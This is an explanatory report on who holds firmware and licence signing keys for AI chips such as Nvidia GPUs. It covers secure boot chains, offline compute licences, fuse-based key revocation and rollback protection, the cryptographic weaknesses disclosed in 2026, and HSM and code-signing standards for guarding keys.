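# Who holds the signing keys for AI chips: custody, revocation and control of firmware and licence updates

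## What a signing key controls on an AI chip

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading designer. Like a phone or a games console, a modern AI chip runs its low-level code, called firmware, only if that code carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. A signing key is the secret number used to produce these signatures.

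Manufacturers added this check to keep out tampered code. If a chip runs only approved firmware, that firmware could also enforce rules about who uses the chip and for how much computation. Interest in this second use grew after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes the motive: exporters and officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has gone abroad.

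Such a rule is only as secure as the control over the key, because anyone who can sign new firmware can rewrite the rule. A technical proposal therefore also raises the institutional question of who should hold the key. Nobody has yet governed an AI chip with jointly held keys, and the arguments draw heavily on experience with other devices and other kinds of key.

### Signatures, hashes and firmware

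A signature scheme uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key (the signing key) secret and publishes the public key. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, as the US standards agency NIST explained in the first edition of its signature standard.

Signing takes two steps. A hash function first condenses the data, whatever its size, into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-384, the function Nvidia uses, gives a digest of 384 bits, or 48 bytes, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. The signer then combines the digest with the private key. In RSA, the scheme on Nvidia's chips, the public key contains a very large number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The private key is another exponent d, chosen so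 that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo n, returns the original number. For a digest h, padded out to full length, the signature is

s = hᵈ mod n

and the verifier computes sᵉ mod n and compares the result with a digest worked out afresh from the data. Nobody has published a practical way to recover d from the public key when n is 3,072 bits long.

A valid signature shows that someone signed the data with a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, as Chen, Moody and colleagues note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the current US standard. It doesn't show that the contents are safe or lawful, or that the signer had permission to use the key.

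A signature scheme can also become less secure over time as new attacks are found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack put no production system at risk, but a chip with one scheme fixed in its silicon will rely on that scheme for its whole working life.

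An AI chip has several components that each run their own firmware. Firmware is harder for an owner to modify or replace than ordinary software, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A device with secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at every start and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Many devices also have rollback protection, which uses a stored version number to block older releases whose signatures are still valid.

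### How an Nvidia GPU starts

Public documentation of these checks on AI chips is thin. One of the better accounts is the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a set of notes for programmers working on an open-source driver. It covers Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B200. The sequence runs as follows:

1. At power-on, a small dedicated processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts from read-only memory inside the GPU. No update can change that code, so it serves as the chip's root of trust, the part on which every later check depends.
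2. The driver on the host computer waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up. It then sends one message with the location of the next piece of firmware (the FMC), a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3072 public key, a signature and some settings.
3. The FSP checks the signature. If the check succeeds, it starts the FMC.
4. The FMC authenticates and launches GSP-RM, the larger body of firmware that manages the GPU.

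Engineers call this a chain of trust. The previous generation, Ampere, had a longer chain with stages on several processors, but it worked on the same principle. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes firmware images that carry their own 384-byte RSA signatures.

In step 2, the driver supplies the public key together with the signature. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign firmware with it, so the check can't keep out unauthorised firmware unless the FSP also compares the supplied key with a record it already holds. The kernel documentation doesn't explain that comparison. Chips commonly compare the key with a fingerprint of the accepted key stored in fuses, which are bits that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Only the holder of the private key behind that fingerprint can put new code into the chain.

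### Firmware, licences and policy updates

A governance scheme would use signatures on three kinds of thing. Firmware is the most basic, since it contains the enforcement program. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that existing chips could start enforcing licences within a year through a firmware update alone. The chips would need signature checks on firmware, rollback protection and some memory that an owner can't easily rewrite, and Nvidia's public description of the H100 suggests that it has all three.

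A licence is a small signed file that lets a chip run for a limited time or a limited amount of work. Petrie's version has four parts:

- the identity number of the one chip it applies to
- an allowance, which in the example is 10¹⁵ clock cycles
- a serial number, higher than that of any licence the chip has used before
- the regulator's signature over the rest

At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed, that allowance lasts a little under seven days.

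When the chip starts, or when it has used up an allowance, it checks its memory for a licence. The licence must carry the chip's own identity number, a new serial number, a reasonable allowance and a signature that verifies against the regulator's public key. If it does, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and checks for a licence again. The design is fail-closed, meaning the chip does not compute at all without a valid licence. The identity number prevents an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one file, and the serial number prevents reuse. This is usually called offline licensing because it needs no network connection.

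O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, allow for a chip that slows down instead of stopping. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a licence that specifies an AI model, rather than a chip as Petrie's does, along with a compute budget, a time window and a policy. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations and data transfers, and the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that designers could adapt those counters to enforce a maximum set by a licence. Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors under the name Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a working precedent.

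A policy update can change the rules without changing the program that applies them. CNAS gives the example of a cap on fast communication between chips, which would stop a buyer from joining exported chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The exporter could adjust the cap as training methods change. Nvidia's chips already separate settings from code to some extent. The Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs", such as the confidential computing mode, that a request to the FSP can change without new firmware. The documentation doesn't state what authorization a change requires. A governance scheme would have to specify this, most likely by requiring a signature on the new values.

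Owners have little reason to install an update that restricts them. Petrie and Aarne address this by having each licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops once its current licence runs out. An owner with a three-month licence could therefore ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten this delay but create more work for everyone who runs chips.

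### Which key outranks the other

It's tempting to assume that the regulator's key is the one that counts, since the regulator decides who gets a licence. In Petrie's design this is wrong, and it takes only three facts about the chip to see why:

1. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature matches the regulator's public key.
2. The chip reads that public key from its own firmware.
3. The chip accepts any firmware that carries the chipmaker's signature and a high enough version number.

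The holder of the firmware key can release firmware with a different public key for checking licences. A chip running that firmware accepts licences from the holder of the new key and rejects the regulator's. The firmware key's holder could also release a version with no licence check. The regulator can't reverse either change, because the licence key can't sign firmware. The regulator's power to issue or withhold licences lasts only as long as the chipmaker leaves the regulator's key in place.

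*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) uses the same nesting in a design for small devices that run AI models. The model's distributor embeds the public half of one signing key in a system image, then signs that image with the device's secure boot key. No conflict arises because the distributor does both jobs. When a regulator and a chipmaker divide them, the regulator depends on its legal power over the chipmaker, and the cryptography adds little to that power.

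The firmware key holder still needs somebody to install the new release. An owner who dislikes licensing will install a version without it, so the firmware key and a willing owner are enough to loosen the rules. Tightening the rules on chips already in the field usually takes both the firmware key, to sign the stricter release, and the licence key, to force owners to install it by making it the minimum version.

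O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which the chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, such as fuses. The firmware key holder could then no longer overwrite the regulator's key. But if updatable firmware still performs the licence check, a new release can use a different key or skip the check. The firmware key holder can therefore override the regulator unless the licence check, the meter and the halting mechanism are all in fixed hardware that no update can change.

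| Action | Regulator's key inside chipmaker-signed firmware | Regulator's key in fuses, enforcement in fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or withhold licences | Licence key holder | Licence key holder |
| Substitute a different regulator's key | Firmware key holder | Nobody |
| Remove the licence check | Firmware key holder | Nobody |
| Restore control after a thief copies the licence key | Firmware key holder, through an update | Nobody, unless the chip has spare keys |

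The last row shows the drawback of independence. If the public key for checking licences is in firmware, the chipmaker can respond to theft of the matching private key by shipping a new public key, but if the chip has a single fused key that can't be revoked, the thief can keep making valid licences for as long as the chips last. Theft of the firmware signing key is worse in the first arrangement, because the thief gains every power in that column except the ability to sign as the regulator. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the key if an employee of the chipmaker can slip a hidden flaw into a genuine release.

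A third option is to share control at the top of the order. Petrie and Aarne sketch a chip that hashes a proposed firmware update, checks for valid signatures from different approved signers and accepts the update once k of the n signers have signed. If the approved signers were the chipmaker and the regulator, and the chip required both, neither could drop the licence check or fix an urgent security flaw alone. The threshold could vary with the stakes, so that a small change to a settings file needs fewer signatures than a new system. An update could also change the list of signers, so any group large enough to approve one could remove the others unless the chip's fixed logic forbids it.

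All of these arrangements depend on the chip's signature check working, so careful custody of a key does not protect against an attacker who can defeat the check.

### Custody, authority and the candidates

Custody of a key means physical and legal possession of it, together with the procedure for using it. Signing authority is the right to decide what gets signed. One organisation may have both, but they are easy to separate. In Petrie's scheme, the regulator decides on applications and signs the licences, while the chipmaker may deliver them from servers it already runs. A government could go further and leave the key itself with the chipmaker, in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, on the condition that staff sign only what the regulator approves. The chipmaker would then have custody of the key, while the regulator would have signing authority.

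A signature made with the right key passes the chip's check whether or not anyone approved it. Anyone with authority over a key they don't hold therefore depends on law, audits and the custodian's honesty. Chandra and colleagues conclude from this that whoever holds the licence key that the hardware trusts *is* the governance authority, and that custody is a basic assumption of the whole scheme. That seems right about custody, but the licence key may not be the highest key. Where updatable firmware determines which licence key the hardware trusts, the holder of the firmware key has the final say.

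The candidates to hold one or both keys are these:

- The chipmaker controls the signing of its firmware today and already sets some conditions of use: in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, Nvidia began to require proof of location from foreign companies that rent out its data center GPUs.
- A single government could hold the licence key through its export-control agency, or could order a chipmaker within its jurisdiction to sign on its behalf.
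- Several parties, such as rival states or a mix of companies and regulators, could hold separate keys or shares of one key, so that no signature is possible without k of them.
- An international body could hold a key under a treaty, with its own staff and its own rules for what to sign.
- An escrow agent, which Chandra and colleagues list next to regulators and panels of stakeholders, would keep the key and sign only when conditions set by others are met.
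- The chip's owner could hold the firmware key and decide what the hardware runs, which protects the owner from everyone else on this list and makes it hard to enforce any rule the owner dislikes.

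## Hardware documents: how keys are fused, revoked and protected against rollback

Before anyone uses a firmware key, the factory burns a fingerprint of the only keys the chip will ever accept into each chip's fuses. It also leaves a limited number of fuses blank for cancelling keys and blocking old firmware. If a key is later stolen, its legitimate holder can recover only as far as the fuses allow.

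Public documents on data center GPUs omit most of the figures. The Linux kernel notes on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations give the signature scheme and the hash function, and Petrie inferred from Nvidia's description of the H100 that the chip has rollback protection. Neither source gives the number of keys a GPU accepts, the number it can revoke or the size of its version counter.

The best evidence on how keys are fused, revoked and protected against rollback comes from two products other than Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* describes the fuses in Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots, for companies that build devices around it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies the read-only code that makes the first checks in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can put inside data center chips. The H100 may work differently from both.

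### A fingerprint that covers many keys

Fuses are scarce, so Jetson Thor uses them to store one 64-byte hash that covers 16 keys. A single RSA-3072 public key would take 384 bytes. The device maker hashes each public key, joins the 16 results together and hashes the whole list. To check a key, the boot code needs that key and the hashes of the other 15. It then rebuilds the list, hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses.

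Nobody can add keys to the list after the factory burns the hash, so a maker who has prepared only one key by then has no spares for the life of the device. Nvidia therefore suggests generating all 16 key pairs at the start, including those the maker may not need for years.

Any one of the 16 keys can sign a boot image. If a chipmaker and a regulator each held one, either could release firmware without the other. Joint control needs a chip that requires more than one signature.

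Caliptra does demand more than one. Its firmware carries a signature made with elliptic curves (ECDSA, a widely used alternative to RSA with much shorter keys) and a second, post-quantum signature. The second uses either LMS, which relies only on hash functions, or ML-DSA, a US standard based on the mathematics of lattices. The read-only code works through the file as follows:

1. It reads the unsigned opening part of the file, which contains lists of key hashes, the public keys in use and the signatures.
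2. It hashes the lists and compares the result with a 384-bit vendor hash in the fuses. If they differ, the chip does not start.
3. It looks up the keys in use in the revocation fuses, which have a separate mask (a row of bits, one per key) for each algorithm.
4. It verifies the signatures on a short header. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each firmware image, so the same signatures cover everything.
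5. It compares the firmware's security version number with the counter in the fuses.

The format doesn't allow an elliptic-curve signature on its own. It also doesn't require one organisation to hold both vendor keys, so a chipmaker could in principle keep one and give the other to a regulator. CHIPS Alliance doesn't propose this, and it would leave control with a single holder if either algorithm failed. The format also allows signatures by the machine's owner, but those concern a separate dispute.

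| | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Jetson Thor | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scheme | RSA-3072 | RSA-3072, ECDSA P-256 or ECDSA P-521 | ECDSA P-384 together with LMS or ML-DSA |
| Keys the chip can accept | No public figure | 16 | 4 ECDSA, plus 32 LMS or 4 ML-DSA |
| Revocation fuses | No public figure | For 15 of the 16 keys | Masks of 4 bits (ECDSA), 32 (LMS) and 4 (ML-DSA) |
| Version counter | Probably present, no public size | Optional on its predecessor, Orin | 128 bits |
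| Who chooses the keys | Nvidia | The device maker | The chip's manufacturer |

### Rotation, revocation and anti-rollback

Rotation means signing new releases with a different key. On Thor, the maker changes the active key's number in a file and signs the next bootloader (the program that starts the rest of the software) with that key. The fuses don't change, so the old key still works and devices with older software keep starting. But the list of keys is fixed, so each rotation leaves the maker with one fewer new key to switch to. With a new key every year, a Thor maker would reach its last key in the sixteenth year, and a Caliptra vendor would reach its last elliptic-curve key in the fourth.

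Revocation burns a fuse so that the chip stops accepting a key. It blocks everything the key ever signed, good releases included. Suppose a Thor maker wants to revoke keys 0, 1 and 5:

1. The maker writes the list as a row of bits with positions 0, 1 and 5 set, which is 100011 in binary, and adds it to the boot configuration.
2. The maker signs the new bootloader with a key whose number is higher than any on the list, in this case 6 or above.
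3. The device installs the bootloader in both of its boot chains, the two copies it keeps in case one fails. An update over the network has to run twice, once for each copy.
4. When the device restarts, its early boot software burns the fuses.

If the maker had signed with key 2 instead, the device would have revoked keys 0 and 1 but not key 5, because an update can revoke only keys with lower numbers than its own. A thief with key 9 could revoke keys 0 to 8 on any device that installed the thief's update, and the maker would need key 10 or above to respond. Key 15 can revoke all the others and is itself permanent. The last of the three keys on Nvidia's Orin is also permanent, so a maker of either device should guard the last key most strictly and use it least.

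Anti-rollback leaves the key valid and blocks old releases, such as one with a known security hole. Caliptra does this with its 128-bit counter.

A fuse counter fills up one bit at a time (0001, 0011, 0111 and so on) because a burnt fuse can't be reset. Ordinary binary wouldn't work, since going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which clears a bit. A counter with 128 fuses therefore allows 128 steps, which last about 10.7 years at one step a month or about 2.5 years at one a week. A chip with a working life of five years could use one step roughly every two weeks. After the last step, the chip still runs new firmware, but it can no longer block earlier releases that share the final number.

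That would be few fuses for a governance scheme that changed its rules every week, but a chipmaker can make them last. Releases that fix nothing dangerous can share a version number. The chipmaker can also send rules as signed data, with a serial number stored in ordinary protected memory. Petrie and Aarne's licences each specify a minimum firmware version, which retires old releases without burning a fuse. Fuses are then needed only when a return to old firmware would defeat the licence check itself.

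Revoking a key and advancing the rollback counter can't substitute for each other. The counter doesn't stop someone with a stolen key, who can put any version number on a forged release. Revoking a key to block one flawed release uses up that key and also blocks every sound release signed with it.

Key revocation and rollback protection are optional on some chips. Thor revokes keys only if the maker sets a particular fuse bit, and Nvidia's basic configuration example leaves that bit off. On Orin, the ratchet that stops earlier software from undoing the effect of a revocation has its own fuse. On Caliptra, a single fuse permanently turns off the version check. A regulator who relied on these features would have to inspect both the chip's design and how the factory set the fuses in each batch.

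### The owner who doesn't want the update

The chip burns the fuse that revokes a key only after someone installs a signed update containing the revocation. This works when a stolen key could be used against the owner. A hospital or a bank, for example, wants its machines to reject such a key. Under a licensing scheme, however, the owner may benefit from the theft because the stolen key unlocks the chip, and such an owner will not install the update. The version counter has the same weakness, since it advances only when newer firmware is installed.

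One of Thor's safeguards makes refusal even easier. The device won't revoke a key while either boot chain depends on it, because doing so could stop the machine from starting. An owner could therefore block the revocation indefinitely by running the new bootloader from one chain and keeping an old one in the other. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver supplies part of the firmware, so an owner who keeps the old driver also keeps that part of the old firmware.

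Expiring licences that demand newer firmware are the best-known remedy. How well they work depends on what has leaked:

- If no key has leaked and the owner merely dislikes a new rule, expiry works, with a delay as long as the licence.
- If the licence key has leaked, the owner can write new licences for the old firmware. Expiry achieves nothing, because the owner controls the renewals.
- If the firmware key has leaked, the owner can sign firmware with no licence check. Expiry then helps only on a chip where fixed hardware does the checking and a different key signs the licences.

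So expiry deals well with reluctance and badly with theft. It also stops honest owners' chips whenever the licensing authority is out of action.

A second remedy is attestation, in which the chip reports its firmware to another party. Caliptra has the components for this. Its fuses hold a secret unique to each chip. The read-only code uses that secret to derive a private key for the chip's identity, and the manufacturer can certify the matching public key. The chip can then sign a statement of what firmware it is running, and a cloud customer, a licence server or another chip in the same cluster can reject it if the firmware is out of date.

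The statement should include a hash of the firmware as well as the version number. Someone with a stolen firmware key can give a forgery any version number, but can't make it hash to the same value as an approved release. Code that can't be changed has to compute the hash before the firmware starts, or the forgery could report a false one.

Caliptra can also tie secrets to firmware versions through what CHIPS Alliance calls a key ladder. It computes each version's key from the next version's key with a one-way function, so firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but never for newer ones. A supplier could encrypt data, perhaps a model's weights, so that only up-to-date firmware can read it. This would shut out an owner who stays on an old genuine release, but a forger could still get the key by claiming the highest version.

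Attestation affects only owners who need something from whoever checks the report. A company that rents out GPUs needs customers, who can insist on a valid report, but someone training their own models on a hidden cluster can do without one.

The third remedy, servicing conditions, relies on the same kind of dependence. The chipmaker could refuse repairs, replacements and new software to any owner whose chips don't report current firmware, much as Nvidia already requires proof of location from some foreign cloud companies. This needs no new hardware beyond attestation, and it puts real pressure on businesses that want the newest drivers. But the pressure builds slowly and has little effect on buyers of smuggled chips, who have no support contract to lose.

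Attestation and servicing conditions are probably enough for the ordinary cloud industry, and they are less likely than expiry to stop chips by accident. But only expiry can affect a chip whose owner is willing to work in isolation.

### Losing an algorithm instead of a key

If a thief copies one signing key, the algorithm still protects the others, and the chipmaker can revoke the stolen key and switch to a spare. A broken algorithm is much worse, because an attacker with a practical way to compute private keys from public ones can obtain the private key for every published key of that type, including private keys that never left a vault. The attacker can then sign updates, and the chip can't distinguish a genuine revocation from a forged one.

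Spare keys of the same type give brief protection. The fuses and key lists contain only hashes of the unused keys, and an attacker can't recover a public key from its hash. A spare is safe until the chipmaker ships the first release containing its public key, from which the attacker can start computing the private key.

This stopped being a remote concern on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the US agency for signals intelligence and the protection of classified networks, issued a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster.

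Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch to an existing algorithm will remove them. They added that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

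Neither the companies nor the agencies disclosed:

- which algorithms are affected
- at what key sizes
- what an attack would cost
- how the attacks work
- exactly when the researchers found them

In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) also named no affected algorithm, but said it remained confident in the post-quantum standards. On 6 December, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies still would not publish their methods.

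Specialists have tried to infer what the NSA's advisory doesn't explain. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but hadn't listed RSA, and concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the same wording could have appeared without any new attack.

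Garrett (2026) reports in *What do we do with keys?* that the makers of Chrome and Firefox have both announced moves away from P-256, which is a better clue but still an indirect one. Soghoian (2026) reports a wider warning in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected.

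RSA-3072 matters most for AI chips because Hopper and Blackwell use it. Nobody has publicly reported breaking it. The NSA's advisory, as Valsorda quotes it, still accepts RSA-3072 or P-384 for root keys when operators update their infrastructure, and allows RSA-2048 for some old equipment. Prince's advice is a reason to plan for a change, but it is not evidence that anyone can forge Nvidia's signatures. The P-256 key that Thor allows looks less safe, and a maker choosing keys today has good reason to avoid it.

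There is also some uncertainty about the post-quantum schemes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research on lattices, which Anthropic had published a few days earlier, weakens the mathematical case for ML-DSA but doesn't provide a practical attack. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standard over the long run. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers saw no threat to cryptography in use. Caliptra requires two signatures based on unrelated branches of mathematics, so a forger would have to break both. This seems wise, since firmware keys have to last as long as the hardware.

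### Which chips could change algorithm

An update can replace a signature check only if the check is in updatable code. Licence checks of the kind Petrie describes are in firmware, as are checks on policy updates, so a chipmaker could move both to ML-DSA with one release. On Jetson devices, the fuse-based checks end at the bootloader and later software has its own keys, so the later stages are easier to change.

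The first signature check is hard to migrate because it is in read-only memory. Moving only the later stages to a post-quantum algorithm gives no protection against an attacker who can forge signatures under the old one, because that attacker can pass the first check and replace all the code that follows, including the new checks.

The documented chips differ widely in what their first stage allows:

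- Caliptra 2.1 already has LMS and ML-DSA in its read-only code, and a fuse selects which of them accompanies the elliptic-curve signature.
- Thor accepts RSA-3072, P-256 and P-521 keys, and one list can mix them. A maker who fused several types can revoke the weak ones and carry on with the others. Nvidia also lists XMSS, another scheme based on hash functions, but marks it as "currently not supported". If the read-only code lacks the XMSS check, no update can add it.
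- Orin accepts the same three types, but all three of a device's keys must be of one type and strength. If that type fails, the device has nothing to switch to.
- For Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, public documents don't establish whether read-only or updatable code makes the RSA-3072 check, so nobody outside Nvidia can be sure that an update could replace it.

Garrett gives the example of TPMs (small security chips in computers). Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, so their owners can either use the less bad of the two or replace the hardware.

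Migrating to a stronger key also requires removing the old ones, because, as Valsorda notes, authentication becomes secure only once a system trusts no vulnerable key. A Thor maker who has moved to P-521 must still revoke each P-256 key on every device, which brings back the problem of the unwilling owner. If the sixteenth key, which is permanent, is of the weak type, the device will always accept forgeries, so the choice of algorithm for that key deserves as much thought as its custody.

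The choice of a new signature scheme also affects the people who hold the keys. An ML-DSA signature in Caliptra takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature and 1,620 for LMS, so older message formats may have no room for it. LMS signatures are smaller, but each LMS key can produce only a fixed number of them, because every signature uses up a one-time key. The layout of Caliptra's signatures implies a tree 15 levels deep, which allows 32,768 signatures per key. That is ample for firmware releases but could run out quickly if the same key signed a weekly licence for every chip.

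The holder of an LMS key must also never use a one-time key twice, because two signatures from the same one can let an attacker forge a third. An ordinary backup is dangerous because it may not record which one-time keys the original has already used. Several custodians with copies of one LMS key would need a shared, reliable record of every signature. ML-DSA is easier to operate because it has no one-time keys to track, but its security relies on lattice problems.

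Buyers may force chipmakers to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms in new designs. According to Otto, new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Chips already installed will keep their existing read-only memory.

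## Standards and operating practice: how companies guard and use signing keys

A chip's fuses let its maker recover from a stolen key only a few times, so most of the protection has to come from how the company guards the key and decides what to sign. Even if the key is never stolen, an employee without access to it can get a bad release signed by misleading the people who have access, and every chip will accept that release.

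*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a short guide from NIST and the NSA, observes that one organisation typically controls every part of firmware signing. It writes the code, approves it, runs the signing system and writes the device's signature check. This is efficient, but the chips can accept a release that no outsider has seen.

### One release, from source code to signature

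Suppose a chipmaker wants to release firmware with a tighter cap on communication between chips. In a workflow like the one Cooper and colleagues describe, things could go wrong at six points:

1. Programmers write the change in a version control system, which records each edit and its author. A dishonest programmer, or an intruder with a programmer's password, could add a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.
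2. A build server compiles the source code into the binary image that the chip will run. Anyone who controls the server can add code that never appears in the source, as the attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds did.
3. Testers sign the image with a test key and try it on development chips. Many people can use that key, so a factory that fused its fingerprint into production chips by mistake would let all of them sign for those chips.
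4. One or more approvers examine the release and submit it for signing. An approver may be corrupt or careless, or may honestly approve an image that the build server has already altered.
5. The signing system checks the approvals and sends the image's digest to an HSM, which signs it with the production key. An administrator could edit the list of approvers or send the digest of a different image.
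6. The company publishes the signed image. An attacker can't change it any more, but can hide it from users or offer them an older release.

The HSM protects only the fifth step, and only in part. It keeps the private key inside, signs the digests it receives and erases the key if someone tries to open the case. An intruder can't copy the key, so they lose the ability to sign once the company cuts off access. This is much safer than keeping the key in an ordinary file, which a thief could use for years. But the HSM receives only a 48-byte digest, which doesn't show whether it came from the approved release or from a version with no licence check.

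The remaining protection has to come from controls on people. Cooper and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the list of who can submit code for each project, and having different people submit code and administer the signing system. They also recommend isolating that system from other networks as far as possible and protecting its logs so that an intruder can't overwrite past entries. Separating the two jobs is probably the most valuable of these measures, because one person with both could submit an image, fake the approvals and alter the logs to hide it.

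### What the standards require, and of whom

The US government has laboratories test HSMs and similar devices against a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft revision of NIST's main guidance on keys, summarise them:

- Level 1 requires no special physical protection, and ordinary software can qualify.
- Level 2 adds seals or locks that show tampering, and operators log in by role.
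- Level 3 identifies each operator individually and has a high probability of detecting and responding to an attempt to open the device. Keys enter or leave only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel or in pieces that different people handle.
- Level 4 requires a second login factor, such as a physical token, and erases unprotected keys if anyone breaks through the case from any direction.

Level 3 seems a sensible minimum for a firmware key, since a log that records only a role can't show which employee made a bad signature. But the test covers the device and gives little evidence of how the company controls its use, and even a level 4 HSM will sign a malicious release if authorised operators submit one. A buyer should also ask which standard a device passed. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to move to a historical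 list in September 2026, although NIST supports continued use of those devices in existing systems.

Barker and Barker suggest that an organisation use a private signing key for at most one to three years and then destroy it. The main reason is that the risk of someone gaining unauthorised access to the key grows with time, rather than the risk of codebreaking. Used one after another for three years each, Caliptra's four elliptic-curve keys would last 12 years.

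Destroying a private key, unlike revoking it in fuses, doesn't require the chip owner's cooperation. Once every copy is gone, nobody can sign new firmware with that key, even for chips that still accept it. Destroying the key doesn't help if a thief already has a copy.

The same concern about access applies to fused key lists. If a Jetson maker prepares all 16 key pairs at the start, the last one might sit in a safe for 15 years or more before its first use. The maker should store the spares in several places, or a thief could take the current key and all its replacements in one break-in.

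*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) deals with the device rather than the signing office. It describes how to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen and recover quickly. Recovery often means restoring a stored copy. On a chip that enforces licences, that copy would also have to pass the current rollback check. Otherwise, an owner could damage the new firmware on purpose to get the old version back.

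The strictest of these rules come from industry. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) apply to certification authorities, the companies that issue certificates linking a public key to a named software publisher. The Forum's members include these authorities and the makers of browsers and operating systems. Its main requirements are:

- Since June 2023, publishers must keep their signing keys in hardware that meets at least FIPS 140-2 level 2 or an equivalent standard.
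- An authority must keep its own keys in hardware that meets level 3 or an equivalent, and must generate them under the control of several people.
- For a root key, the authority must also follow a written script while an auditor watches or a camera records, and the auditor must report on the result.
- A code-signing certificate issued since 1 March 2026 can last at most 460 days. The previous limit was 39 months.

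The June 2026 version sets key sizes only for RSA, ECDSA and an older scheme called DSA. A large quantum computer could break all three, so even current rules can lag behind developments in cryptography.

These requirements cover publicly trusted certificates. A chip that checks firmware against a fingerprint fused in by its maker doesn't use such a certificate, so the requirements don't apply to its firmware key. NIST's key-management guidance is voluntary outside government, and the code-signing and resilience papers are recommendations. FIPS 140-3 matters to companies that sell cryptographic products to the US or Canadian governments. None of these documents obliges a chipmaker to keep a GPU firmware key in an HSM or to have two people approve a release. Cooper and colleagues only advise organisations to "consider" two-person approval. A government could require these practices as a condition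 of a purchase or an export licence.

### Root, intermediate and short-lived keys

A key hierarchy lets a company sign a release every few weeks without using its most important key, the root key, each time. The root key stays offline and signs only certificates for intermediate keys, each of which covers a product line or a region. The intermediate keys certify short-lived keys, which sign the releases. The device trusts the root key and checks the chain of certificates from it down to the firmware.

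Cooper and colleagues describe roots of this sort as normal practice, because a company can replace a stolen lower key without changing what its devices trust. AMD's public certificates for its server processors follow the same pattern, with a root, an intermediate for each processor generation and a key for each chip. However, they certify the chip's identity, not its firmware.

If a fleet of 4 million chips were split evenly among 40 intermediate keys, each key would cover 100,000 chips. Stealing one intermediate key would expose 2.5% of the fleet, while stealing the root key would expose all of it.

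The 2.5% figure holds only if each chip has a group number in its fuses and boot code that rejects certificates for other groups. If chips accept any intermediate key that the root has certified, the stolen key works on the whole fleet until the company revokes it.

Splitting the fleet also makes it more likely that some key will leak. If each intermediate has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one is

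1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The expected exposure is still 1% of the fleet a year, the same as with one key for everything and a 1% chance of theft. But the company now has a large chance of losing a small part of the fleet instead of a small chance of losing all of it.

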